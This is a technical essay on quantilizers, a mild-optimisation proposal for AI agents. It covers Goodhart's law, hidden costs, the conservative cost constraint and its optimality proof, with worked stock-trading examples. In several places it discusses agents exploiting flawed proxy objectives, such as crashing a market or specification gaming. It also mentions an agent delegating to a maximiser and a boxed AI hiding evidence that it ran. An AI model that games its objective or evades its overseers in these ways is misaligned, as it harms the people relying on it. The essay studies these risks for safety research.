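# Quantilizers and the conservative cost constraint: can mild optimisation be formally justified?

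## Proxy objectives and why maximising them can go wrong

A quantilizer is a proposed kind of artificial agent that draws an action at random from the better-scoring part of a trusted distribution, rather than looking for the action that scores highest on its objective. The designers choose the distribution, which might be the things a person would plausibly do in the same position. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015 while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. *Quantilization*, an entry in the topic index of LessWrong, the online forum where much of this literature appeared, calls the quantilizer a theoretical tool more than a design that anyone could build, so the interest lies in what its mathematics can justify.

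### The maximiser and its objective

Taylor offered the quantilizer as an alternative to the expected-utility maximiser, a common model of an idealised agent. Let A be the set of actions open to the agent, W the state of the world, about which the agent is uncertain, and U a utility function, which gives a number to each combination of action and world. The maximiser takes the action

a* = argmax over a in A of E[U(a, W)],

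that is, the action whose utility is highest on average over everything the agent is unsure of. From here on U(a) stands for that average. Nothing in the formula concerns what sort of action a* is. A plan that no person would ever think of competes on equal terms with a routine one, and it wins if its score is higher by any margin at all.

This does no harm as long as U covers everything its designers care about. The abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* gives Taylor's example of a U that leaves something out, in which an agent is tasked with winning money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose that the best ordinary trading plan earns a million dollars, and that a strange plan earns a million and one but crashes the market. Without any malice or error in reasoning, the maximiser takes the strange plan because U does not count the crash. MIRI adds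 a medical example, in which an agent tasked with curing cancer lowers the cancer rate by raising the rate of another terminal illness.

In both cases U is a *proxy utility*, an objective that only approximates the *true utility* V, which is what the designers want. The agent does not fully know V, and the designers usually use a proxy because they cannot write V down. Maximising U can go wrong because U and V differ, so it matters how they differ.

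### Goodhart's law

Economists have found the same problem in policy-making. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four of the mechanisms that the saying covers. *Extremal* Goodhart matters most for quantilizers. It occurs when a proxy that tracks the goal across ordinary situations stops tracking it where the proxy takes extreme values. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the noise in the proxy. In causal Goodhart, intervening breaks the link between proxy and goal. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its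 own aims breaks that link.

Extremal Goodhart can occur because the proxy is too simple: it was fitted to familiar cases, where the omitted terms were too small to notice. Suppose an action has intensity x, its true utility is V = x − x²/100, and everyone's experience lies between x = 0 and x = 5. Over that range the proxy U = x is never wrong by more than 0.25, so few people would object to it. But an agent that maximises U chooses the largest x it can. True utility peaks at x = 50. At x = 100 the proxy is 100 and true utility is zero, and at x = 200 true utility is −200.

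A proxy can also be exactly right where people observed it, while a different relationship holds further out. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand. The measured speed may be a sound guide to damage below that limit but fails above it, and even the most careful analysis of data from calmer days would not have revealed this.

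### The optimizer's curse

A proxy can also mislead without any systematic error. If an agent picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, even when every estimate was unbiased beforehand. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

For example, suppose ten actions are each worth exactly 0, and the agent's estimate of each is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Each estimate is unbiased. But the agent picks an action with an estimate of +1 unless all ten errors are negative, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. On average, it therefore overestimates its chosen action by about 0.998. The average overestimate grows with the number of actions, and with only two it would be 0.5.

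This is how regressional Goodhart works, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that it is unavoidable for any inexact measure. Taken alone, it is a weak reason to stop maximising, because the agent in the example expected 1 and got 0 but could not have got more by choosing differently. How much harm maximising does depends on the shape of the error distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyse this in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*. They model the measure as the goal plus an error, keep only the top fraction of options by the measure, and track the correlation between measure and goal within that fraction as it shrinks.

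If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve, the correlation fades extremely slowly and the expected value of the goal keeps rising. If the goal is bounded and the errors are exponential, the goal climbs to a plateau, and further selection is useless but harmless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law. The strong version appears when the errors follow a power law, so that very large ones are rare but not negligible. An option at the very top of the ranking is then there mostly because of an enormous error. The correlation at the top turns negative, and the expected value of the goal rises for a while, then drops sharply.

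They also estimate roughly how selective one should be when errors have such thick tails. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9 over all options, selecting anything narrower than about the top 49 per cent can be counter-productive; at 0.99, the limit is about 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. These fractions are the same sort of quantity as the one the quantilizer is named after, and they are large for proxies that most people would call excellent.

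All these results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Under that assumption, a better option is at least as likely as a worse one to clear a given proxy score, so the options that clear it are, on average, no worse than options picked at random. An outcome far worse than random choice, such as a market crash, requires the error to depend on the goal, with the plans that the proxy overrates most being among the truly terrible ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct errors with a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, letting only the thickness of the tail vary with the goal. They show that as selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal falls towards minus infinity.

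A small average error in the proxy therefore does little to make maximising it safe, because a maximiser tends to choose the actions whose value the proxy overestimates most.

### Hidden costs and a distribution to trust

Taylor's approach combines everything wrong with the proxy into a single unknown function, the *hidden cost* c, without trying to model the errors. The hidden cost of an action is the amount by which the proxy U overstates the true utility V, so c(a) = U(a) − V(a), or zero where the proxy understates the true utility. Hidden costs are therefore never negative, and U(a) − c(a) is either the true utility or an underestimate of it.

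If c could be any function, any action might be disastrous, so the designers need some outside knowledge to limit the harm. In this framework, that knowledge comes from the *base distribution* D, a probability distribution over actions that the designers have reason to trust. The usual suggestion is to take the actions a human might take and weight each by how likely the human is to take it. People have traded shares for a long time, and an ordinary trade does only modest harm on average. Formally, the expected hidden cost of an action drawn from D is at most some number k, the *cost budget*.

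A bound on the average cost is much weaker than a bound on the cost of every action. Suppose an action has a probability of one in a million under D and a hidden cost of one million. It adds only 1 to the expected cost of sampling from D, so a modest k does not rule it out. If it also has the highest proxy utility, a maximiser takes it with certainty and incurs the full million. Sampling from D keeps the action's expected cost at 1, but does no better than the human whose behaviour D describes. Quantilizers are a compromise between maximising and sampling from D.

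Notation varies across the literature. Taylor's paper uses γ for the base distribution, while Ryan Carey's 2019 post *When to use quantilization* uses D. Each symbol below has the same meaning throughout.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | the set of actions |
| D | the base distribution over A |
| S | the agent's own distribution over A, from which it draws its action |
| U | proxy utility |
| V | true utility |
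| c | hidden cost, never negative |
| k | cost budget: an upper bound on the expected hidden cost under D |
| q | the fraction of D, counted from the top by proxy utility, that a quantilizer samples from |
| G | guaranteed value: the lowest expected true utility that S can have, over all hidden costs within the budget k |

### Holding back, and where the proposal came from

*Mild optimisation* means pursuing an objective while deliberately limiting how hard one searches for its maximum. Its older form is satisficing, in which the agent accepts any action that reaches a set threshold. This removes the pressure to earn every last dollar, but it doesn't determine which of the acceptable actions the agent takes, and the plan that crashes the market also reaches the threshold. MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing that adds a base distribution, D. A plan that is very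 unlikely under D remains unlikely to be chosen, even if it scores very highly.

The idea grew out of two forum posts from the middle of 2015. In *The AI, the best human advisor* (LessWrong, 13 July 2015), Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI in a sealed box with an emulation of a human brain. The box outputs a single message of investment advice, and the AI has a strong incentive to leave no evidence that it was ever switched on. With only that incentive, the AI would copy what the emulation would have written, which is safe but of little use. Armstrong therefore counted the evidence only conditionally on success, as how much more likely it is that the AI wrote the message, given that the recipients followed the advice and became ten million dollars richer within a year. In his illustration, the emulation has three weeks of subjective time to think and a 0.1 per cent chance of producing advice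 that good. The AI's best course is then to find a message that does make people rich and that the emulation could have written with a probability of at least 0.01 per cent. Armstrong hoped this would yield the best advice a human could ever give. One commenter pointed out that the probability threshold sets the trade-off between usefulness and risk, and that very lucky human advice might still include a scheme that profits from a catastrophic market crash.

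Taylor's *Learning a concept using only positive examples* was online by 15 July, when a comment under Armstrong's post linked to it. It uses the example of a machine that assembles burritos atom by atom after studying files of real ones. The machine learns a distribution over natural burritos but may be unable to print most of them. If it samples only from those it can print, it might produce a kind that is extremely rare in nature and full of harmful nanomachines. Taylor measured the danger by how much more likely this procedure makes any particular burrito than it was under the natural distribution. If no burrito becomes more than 2ⁿ times as likely, the expected value of any non-negative cost grows by a factor of at most 2ⁿ. She called n the "bits of unnaturalness". Because the bound holds for every such cost function, nobody has to know in advance what could make a burrito harmful.

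Both proposals use a human or natural distribution and limit how far the machine may stray from it. Armstrong's has a goal to pursue within that limit, and Taylor's has a guarantee about costs. Her post "Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint", which LessWrong dates to 28 September 2015, recast both in a single framework. MIRI announced the full paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", in November 2015. It appears among the *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop papers from the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). A shorter post of 9 January 2016 explicitly tied the idea to Goodhart's law.

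Many people would agree that an agent with an imperfect objective should not maximise it fully, but this rule of thumb leaves open how much to hold back and why to do it in a particular way. Proving that a strategy is best requires a decision problem that specifies the available strategies, what the agent does not know, and a standard for comparing strategies. In the title of the September post, Taylor claims such a result for the quantilizer, which is said to have the highest expected proxy utility of any strategy that meets a stated limit on hidden costs. The question is whether holding back really is the solution to such a problem, and whether an agent's designers have reason to think they face that problem. If they do not, they are only adjusting q until the agent's behaviour looks tame enough.

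## What a quantilizer does

A quantilizer uses a base distribution D, a proxy utility U and a fraction q, where 0 < q ≤ 1. The actions can be pictured as segments of a line from 0 to 1, ordered from highest to lowest proxy utility, with each segment as long as its action's base probability. The quantilizer picks a point uniformly at random between 0 and q and takes the action whose segment contains that point.

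The exact definition needs two quantities for each action a. Let h(a) be the total base probability of all actions with a higher proxy utility than a. Let m(a) be the total base probability of all actions with the same proxy utility as a, including a itself. A q-quantilizer takes action a with probability

- S(a) = D(a)/q, if h(a) + m(a) ≤ q;
- S(a) = 0, if h(a) ≥ q;
- S(a) = [D(a)/m(a)] × [(q − h(a))/q], in all other cases.

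The top formula applies to actions wholly before the cut. The part of the line before the cut has length q, so dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to 1. Actions wholly beyond the cut get probability 0. The last formula applies to the action, or group of tied actions, at the threshold. The cut falls inside its stretch of the line, so it gets only the remaining probability.

Definitions of a quantilizer differ in how they handle ties. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli divide the leftover probability among the tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities, as the formula above does. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), Carey puts tied actions in an arbitrary order, and the cutoff can fall anywhere among them. Expected proxy utility is the same either way because tied actions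 have equal scores, but expected hidden cost may differ, since an arbitrary order can give all the leftover probability to the more harmful of two tied actions. Under both rules, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D.

### A worked example

Suppose the stock-trading agent has five plans to choose from. Plan a₁ leaves the account alone, a₂ to a₄ are increasingly ambitious trades, and a₅ is a strange scheme that one human trader in a hundred would try. The scheme crashes the market, which the proxy doesn't measure, so it has a hidden cost of 200.

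| Action | Base probability D | Proxy utility U | Hidden cost c | True utility V | Probability under a 0.2-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.30 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0.15 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.75 |
| a₄ | 0.04 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0.20 |
| a₅ | 0.01 | 100 | 200 | −100 | 0.05 |

The base probabilities of the three top-ranked plans, a₅, a₄ and a₃, add up to exactly 0.20, so a quantilizer with q = 0.2 keeps these three and excludes every plan from a₂ down. Each of the three becomes five times as likely as under the base distribution. The quantilizer can still choose a₅, although some variants exclude the very top of the ranking.

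| | Sampling from D | 0.2-quantilizer | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected proxy utility | 8.2 | 26 | 100 |
| Expected hidden cost | 2 | 10 | 200 |
| Expected true utility | 6.2 | 16 | −100 |

The quantilizer gives up 74 of the 100 available proxy points, but it does best of the three once the hidden cost is counted. If a₅'s hidden cost were below about 78, the maximiser would do better, and if it were above 445, sampling from D without using the scores would do better.

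With q = 0.1, the cutoff falls partway through a₃. Plans a₅ and a₄ account for 0.05 of the 0.1, which leaves 0.05 for a₃, a third of its base probability. Dividing by q gives a₃, a₄ and a₅ probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Expected proxy utility rises to 32, but expected true utility drops to 12, because the quantilizer now takes the harmful plan twice as often.

At q = 1 the quantilizer excludes no actions and imitates D. As q shrinks towards 0, it concentrates on the best action in D's *support*, the set of actions with a base probability above zero. In the example, it takes a₅ every time once q falls to 0.01. Even then it differs from an unrestricted maximiser. Suppose the example also had a sixth plan with a proxy utility of 1,000 and a base probability of zero, because no human would ever try it. The maximiser would take that plan, but a quantilizer never would, however small q is.

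Adding a bonus to the score of actions that are likely under D, and then maximising the total, does not moderate an agent in the same way as a quantilizer's randomness. *When to use quantilization* points out that such agents still tend to settle on a single action. Suppose the bonus in the trading example is some weight times the logarithm of D(a). With a weight below about 25.6 the agent takes a₅ with certainty, and with a larger one it takes a₁, which leaves the account alone, so no weight makes it choose any of the plans in between.

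### Drawing an action in practice

The definition refers to the probability of every action, but an implementation only needs a way to draw actions from D and a way to score them. A generative model trained on human behaviour could supply the draws, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, calls this a natural way to build a quantilizer. The procedure is a form of rejection sampling:

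1. Draw a large number of actions from D and score each one with U.
2. Find the score that separates the top fraction q of these samples from the rest, and use it as the threshold.
3. Draw a new action from D. If it scores below the threshold, discard it and draw again. If it scores above the threshold, take it.
4. If the action scores exactly at the threshold, accept it with the probability that brings the overall acceptance rate to q. In the example with q = 0.1, that means accepting a₃ one time in three.

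Each draw is accepted with probability q, so the agent needs 1/q draws on average for each action it takes, which is five for q = 0.2 and a million for q = 0.000001. The number also varies considerably between decisions. With q = 0.01 the average is 100, but about one decision in twenty takes more than 298 draws. If scoring an action means running a long simulation or asking an expert, this quickly becomes impractical. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the amount of computation required, relative to the advantage gained, as a reason to doubt that the method could compete with others.

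An error in the threshold also affects safety. Suppose an engineer wants q = 0.01 and sets the threshold from 1,000 samples, so that only ten lie at or above it. By chance, the true fraction of D above that threshold could easily be 0.7 per cent. The agent would then be a 0.007-quantilizer, and it could make a harmful action about 143 times, rather than 100 times, as likely as under D. More samples reduce this error but require more scoring.

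*Greedy Actor-Critic* (2018), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes an algorithm that draws N actions, sorts them by estimated value and keeps the top fraction, for instance a fifth, without a separate threshold step. Picking one of the kept actions at random gives an approximate quantilizer, whereas taking the single best of the N is a different rule, best-of-N sampling. The paper instead trains an agent towards the kept actions, and it considers adjusting each sampled action to raise its estimated value before sorting. This adjustment would be a mistake in a quantilizer, because the adjusted actions no longer come from D and some of them may be actions that D would almost never produce.

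One can also do the selection during training. Carey ranked recorded human demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction, so the trained network doesn't need to draw and reject samples. This method discards most of the data. Carey had 3,835 demonstrations for a simulated hopping robot, which leaves a 0.01-quantilizer only about 38 to learn from. The network also only approximates the quantilizer's distribution, and Carey notes that theoretical guarantees for the exact distribution may not carry over to it.

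### Rules that resemble it

Several other decision rules stop short of maximising or have "quantile" in their name, but they give quite different results on the same five plans.

| Rule | Probabilities of a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄, a₅ | Expected U | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.2 | 0, 0, 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 26 | 16 |
| Satisficer: any plan scoring at least 20, with equal chances | 0, 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 50 | −16.7 |
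| Armstrong's variant: plans within 20 per cent of the highest score | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 100 | −100 |
| Median maximiser, if a₅ is a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 and otherwise pays 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Softmax, tuned to the quantilizer's expected U | 0.31, 0.26, 0.18, 0.07, 0.18 | 26 | −9.4 |

A satisficer with an acceptance level of 20 accepts the same three plans as the 0.2-quantilizer, but its rule does not favour the common ones. If it picks each with equal probability, as in the version that Turner and Tadepalli formalise, it chooses the harmful plan a third of the time.

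The fixed level also causes a problem when no action can reach it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns the rewards of several options by trying them. If the level is too high, every option counts as a failure and the algorithm never settles on one. A quantilizer avoids this problem because D always has a top fifth. For the same reason, it acts even when that whole fifth is poor, whereas a satisficer would at least detect that no action reached its level.

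MIRI also worries that a satisficer might build a maximiser and hand the task over, because maximising is an excellent way to clear a threshold. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid delegating if delegating is bizarre under D. The definition guarantees only that delegation is then unlikely. If a human would delegate to a maximiser with probability 0.0001, a 0.2-quantilizer does so with probability at most 0.0005.

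Some papers use the word "quantilising" for what is closer to satisficing. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt and colleagues define an agent that explores until it has visited every state of its environment. It then picks uniformly at random among the states where it observed a reward above a fixed level, and stays there. The agent's average loss is close to zero if the observed reward is wrong in a small enough fraction of all states. The agent does not use a trusted distribution over actions.

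Stuart Armstrong, whose boxed adviser was one of the two sources of the idea, later suggested a variant that chooses among the actions whose scores lie within n per cent of the highest. In the example, the highest score is 100, so only a₅ qualifies when n = 20. Armstrong expected his version to be less likely to let in mediocre actions but more likely to leave only costly ones. It also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. Adding 1,000 to every score doesn't change which actions are better, but it brings all five within 10 per cent of the top. A quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, so this change doesn't affect it.

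Armstrong thought his version would work best with a capped goal, such as building a single paperclip, where many ordinary plans do nearly as well as the best one. The example supports this, since capping the proxy utility at 20 makes a₃, a₄ and a₅ tie for the highest score. An agent that draws from these three in proportion to D then picks them with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, as the 0.2-quantilizer does.

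**Quantile maximisation** has a similar name, but it applies the quantile to the possible outcomes of each act. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, studies a person who judges each act by a chosen quantile of those outcomes, such as the median, and takes the act with the highest one. At one extreme this person looks only at the worst outcome of each act, and at the other only at the best. Chance affects the outcomes but, apart from ties, plays no part in the choice.

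To apply quantile maximisation to the trading plans, we need to know how their outcomes vary. Suppose a₅ has a one in ten chance of paying 1,000 and otherwise pays nothing, while the other plans pay their scores for certain. The mean for a₅ is still 100, so the quantilizer behaves as before. But its median is 0, so a median maximiser chooses a₄, which here has the highest true utility. The rule protects against gambles the agent can see, but not against errors in U. If a₅ pays 100 for certain according to the proxy, a quantile maximiser always chooses it, whichever quantile it uses.

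**Softmax sampling**, the closest relative on the list, takes each action with a probability proportional to D(a) × exp(βU(a)), where β sets how strongly scores count. At β = 0 it imitates D, and as β grows it approaches the maximiser, so it covers the same range as a quantilizer. Softening a choice this way can help in practice. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot-control system made a softmax choice among 75 sampled actions. Without any selection, it completed tasks safely 43.8 per cent of the time, and some values of β raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points.

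In the trading example, softmax with a β of about 0.0335 has an expected proxy utility of 26, the same as the 0.2-quantilizer. But much of softmax's proxy utility comes from a₅, which it takes 18 per cent of the time, and its expected true utility is negative.

With other numbers, softmax can match a quantilizer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example where a generator produces two common answers, with probability 0.49 each, and one rare answer, with probability 0.02. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare answer scores highest even though it is the worst. Sampling from the generator gives an average acceptability of 0.743. As β grows, softmax ends up producing only the rare answer, with an acceptability of 0.4. At β = 50, however, softmax reaches 0.85, the same as a 0.2-quantilizer.

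A softmax agent needs a β that suits the size of the proxy's errors, which the designers do not know. If the proxy utility of a₅ were 200 instead of 100, softmax with the same β would choose a₅ 86 per cent of the time. The 0.2-quantilizer would still choose it 5 per cent of the time, as it would at any higher score.

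## The cost constraint and the proof that quantilizers are optimal under it

In the trading example, the quantilizer did better than both the maximiser and plain imitation, but different hidden costs would have reversed the result. Taylor's theorem instead starts from a limit on hidden costs, without assuming which actions are the costly ones. The quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility of all the strategies that respect this limit.

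### The constraint

The *conservative cost constraint* is a condition on S, the agent's distribution over actions:

Σ S(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a), for every function c from A to the non-negative numbers.

Both sums run over all the actions in A. The left sum is the agent's expected cost, and the right sum is the expected cost of drawing an action from D. So whatever the actions cost, the agent's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of drawing from D. MIRI illustrates this with a factor of 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer.

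The words "for every function" are the most important in the condition because the designers don't know which function is the true hidden cost. If they did, they could subtract it from U and maximise the difference. Because they don't, they must choose S first, and the inequality must then hold for any possible costs.

An agent that always takes a₄, the trade with a proxy utility of 30, has an expected cost of zero under the example's hidden costs, compared with 2 for the human trader. It still fails the constraint for q = 0.2, because a₄ might have been the harmful plan. If c were 100 for a₄ and 0 for everything else, the human trader's expected cost would be 4 and the agent's would be 100, 25 times as much.

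An absolute limit, such as an expected cost of at most 50, would be useless here because every strategy exceeds it for some c with large enough costs. With a limit relative to D, multiplying the costs multiplies both sides by the same factor.

The constraint applies to the average cost, so a 0.2-quantilizer may still draw a₅ and incur the full cost of 200. But it also limits the probability of a bad outcome. If c is 1 for every action that crashes the market and 0 for all others, the expected cost is the probability of a crash. If a human trader would cause a crash with probability one in a million, an agent that meets the constraint with q = 0.01 causes one with probability at most one in 10,000.

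### From costs to probabilities

There are infinitely many cost functions, so nobody could check the constraint one function at a time. Taylor's proof first replaces it with a single inequality for each action, the *probability cap*:

S(a) ≤ D(a)/q, for every action a.

The cost constraint is equivalent to capping the agent's probability of taking each action at 1/q times that action's probability under D.

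The constraint implies the cap. For any action a*, let c be 1 for a* and 0 for every other action. The expected cost is then S(a*) for the agent and D(a*) under D, so the constraint becomes S(a*) ≤ D(a*)/q. Taylor's proof uses the same idea but argues by contradiction and gives a* a cost of 1/D(a*), so that the expected cost under D is exactly 1. Using a cost of 1 has the small advantage of also working when D(a*) is zero.

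Conversely, the cap implies the constraint. Multiplying both sides of S(a) ≤ D(a)/q by c(a) preserves the inequality because c(a) is not negative, and summing over all actions then gives the constraint.

The second half would fail if costs could be negative. Suppose a₁, leaving the account alone, had a hidden cost of −10, meaning it was better than its score, and the other plans had none. The expected cost under D would be −5, so the limit would be five times that, or −25. The 0.2-quantilizer never takes a₁, so its expected cost would be 0, which is above the limit.

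In the example with q = 0.2, the caps on a₃, a₄ and a₅ are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. The caps on a₁ and a₂ are 2.5 and 1.5, which impose no restriction because a probability cannot exceed 1. The quantilizer chooses a₃, a₄ and a₅ exactly as often as their caps allow. Its expected hidden cost was 10, against 2 for sampling from D, which is the full permitted factor of five. The quantilizer reaches that factor only when all the cost lies on actions that are at their caps. If a₂ had a cost of 10, a₃ a cost of 20 and the rest none, the expected cost would be 6 under D and 15 for the quantilizer, half of the permitted 30.

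### Filling the best actions first

The remaining problem is to choose S to maximise Σ S(a)U(a), with every S(a) between 0 and D(a)/q and the probabilities adding up to 1. This is the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone has a sack of limited capacity and several heaps of goods, each worth a certain amount per kilo. The best plan is to take as much as possible of the goods worth most per kilo, then of the next most valuable, and so on until the sack is full, even if only part of the last heap fits. Here the sack holds one unit of probability, the heap for action a contains D(a)/q, and each unit of it is worth U(a).

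For q = 0.2 the filling goes as follows.

| Plan, best first | Proxy utility | Cap | Probability given | Added to expected U | Probability left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₅ | 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.95 |
| a₄ | 30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.75 |
| a₃ | 20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 15 | 0 |
| a₂ | 10 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₁ | 0 | 2.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 26, and the probabilities are those of the 0.2-quantilizer. No other strategy within the caps can do better. Suppose one took a₅ with probability 0.04 and gave the spare 0.01 to a₂. Moving that 0.01 back to a₅ would raise its expected proxy utility by 0.9 without breaking any cap. Any strategy that gives some probability to a lower-scoring action while a higher-scoring one is still below its cap can be improved in the same way.

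A more formal version of the argument uses the threshold score t, which *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* defines as the lowest score that at most a fraction q of the base distribution exceeds. Because the probabilities add up to 1, expected proxy utility can be written as

Σ S(a)U(a) = t + Σ S(a)(U(a) − t).

Actions that score below t make a negative contribution to the last sum, so at best they have probability 0. Actions that score above t make a positive one, and the cap limits each to D(a)/q times (U(a) − t). So for every strategy within the caps,

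Σ S(a)U(a) ≤ t + (1/q) × Σ D(a) × max(0, U(a) − t).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on S. In the example, t is 10, so the bound is 10 + 5 × 3.2 = 26, which the quantilizer attains.

Any strategy that attains the bound must give every action scoring above t its maximum allowed probability and every action scoring below t zero probability. It can differ from the quantilizer only in how it divides the remaining probability among actions that score exactly t, so the optimum is unique up to ties.

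The proof also requires the quantilizer to stay within the cap at the threshold action a, which gets the probability left over after the better actions. Carey proves this as a lemma. The actions at or above the threshold have a combined base probability of at least q, so the leftover is at most D(a)/q. With q = 0.1, for instance, a₃ gets a leftover probability of 0.5, and its cap is 1.5.

The theorem allows a fair comparison between the quantilizer and any other strategy. If 1/q is the largest factor by which a strategy raises any action's probability, then that strategy and the quantilizer with parameter q satisfy the same conservative cost constraint.

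| Rule | Largest S(a)/D(a) | Expected U | Expected U of the matching quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with β of about 0.0335 | 17.7 | 26 | 41 |
| Always taking a₄ | 25 | 30 | 47.5 |
| Satisficer: any plan scoring at least 20, with equal chances | 33.3 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Maximiser | 100 | 100 | 100 |

As the theorem guarantees, the quantilizer never has the lower proxy score, but it can have the lower expected true utility. The agent that always takes a₄ has an expected true utility of 30, while the quantilizer that matches it, with q = 0.04, takes a₅ a quarter of the time and has an expected true utility of −2.5. In this example the cost is on a₅. If it were on a₄ instead, the first agent would incur it every time.

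### Why the best strategy is random

It may seem odd that the best strategy involves chance. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, since each action adds its score times its probability. If nothing restricts the probabilities, a mixture of two actions is therefore never worth more than the better one alone.

The cap changes this because it usually rules out taking one action with certainty, which an agent can do only if D(a) is at least q. With q = 0.2, only a₁ and a₂ meet that condition, and the better of them scores 10. The agent gets an expected score of 26 by mixing three plans, none of which it could take with certainty. The randomness therefore comes from the cap, not from a dislike of risk or a wish to be unpredictable. It disappears once q is as small as the base probability of the best action, as in the example at q = 0.01.

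The more spread out D is, the more widely the agent must spread its choices. Suppose no action has a base probability above one in a million, which is quite plausible if an action is a page of text. With q = 0.01, the agent can then give no action a probability above one in 10,000, so it must randomise over at least 10,000 different actions.

When D covers a continuous range of actions, such as every possible steering angle, each exact action has a base probability of zero. The cap then applies to sets of actions, so the agent may not choose from any set more than 1/q times as often as D does. Any strategy that settles on a single action breaks this cap, whatever the value of q. This rules out maximising a score that includes a bonus for likely actions, and Carey points out that there is no limit to how badly such an agent may perform.

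### Actions that the base distribution never takes

If D(a) is zero, the cap on a is zero too, however small q is. An agent that takes such an action with any positive probability, even one in a billion, breaks the constraint.

The base distribution D is evidence that ordinary actions aren't too costly on average, but not about the cost of an action that has zero probability under D. Such an action could cost a thousand or a trillion without changing the expected cost of drawing from D. Carey shows that if a strategy gives any probability to an action outside D, hidden costs within the budget k can make its expected true utility arbitrarily low.

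The exclusion applies equally to good ideas. The quantilizer can't choose a plan that has zero probability under D, whether it is a market crash that no human trader would ever cause or a cure that no human researcher would ever propose. But it can still choose a plan that is very unlikely under D. If D gives a plan a probability of one in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.000001 may choose it with a probability of up to one in a thousand.

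This is a problem when D has to be estimated from data. A model trained to imitate people may give a tiny probability to an action that no person would take. Sampling from the top of the model's distribution can then break the constraint relative to the human distribution, even if the model is almost always right.

### The constraint as a limit on divergence

Information theory has a standard measure for the largest factor by which one distribution exceeds another. The *max-divergence* of S from D is

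ln [ max over a of S(a)/D(a) ],

where a positive number divided by zero counts as infinity. The probability cap, and with it the conservative cost constraint, amounts to a max-divergence of at most ln(1/q). For q = 0.2 the limit is about 1.61, and for q = 0.01 it is about 4.61. With logarithms to base 2 the limits are about 2.3 and 6.6 bits, and halving q always adds one bit. These are the "bits of unnaturalness" from Taylor's burrito example.

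*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) surveys the family of divergences that includes max-divergence. Each member has an order, which determines how heavily large ratios count. Max-divergence has infinite order, so only the largest ratio counts. Divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the constraint also keeps every other member of the family, including the better-known KL divergence, within ln(1/q).

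Another result extends the guarantee from actions to their outcomes. When two distributions pass through the same random process, the divergence between them does not increase. Here the process is the world, which turns an action into an outcome. If no action is more than 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under D, then no outcome is either. This holds only if an action has the same effects whether the agent or a human takes it.

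The limit applies only to how much likelier an action may become, so the agent can stop taking an action altogether. For example, the 0.2-quantilizer never takes a₁ or a₂, which together make up 80 per cent of the human trader's actions. If a human usually runs a safety check before trading and the agent skips it, any resulting harm has to count as a cost of the plans without the check. The constraint then covers that harm, because those plans can become at most 1/q times as likely.

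Statisticians use the same kind of limit to protect personal data. Under *differential privacy*, adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, so the person's expected utility also changes by at most that factor, for any non-negative utility function. The proof multiplies and sums in the same way as the proof for the cap. The statistician doesn't know which results would hurt which people, just as an agent's designers don't know which actions are costly. Privacy researchers usually treat ε as a fairly small constant, whereas q = 0.01 corresponds to an ε of 4.6.

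### The average over the upper tail

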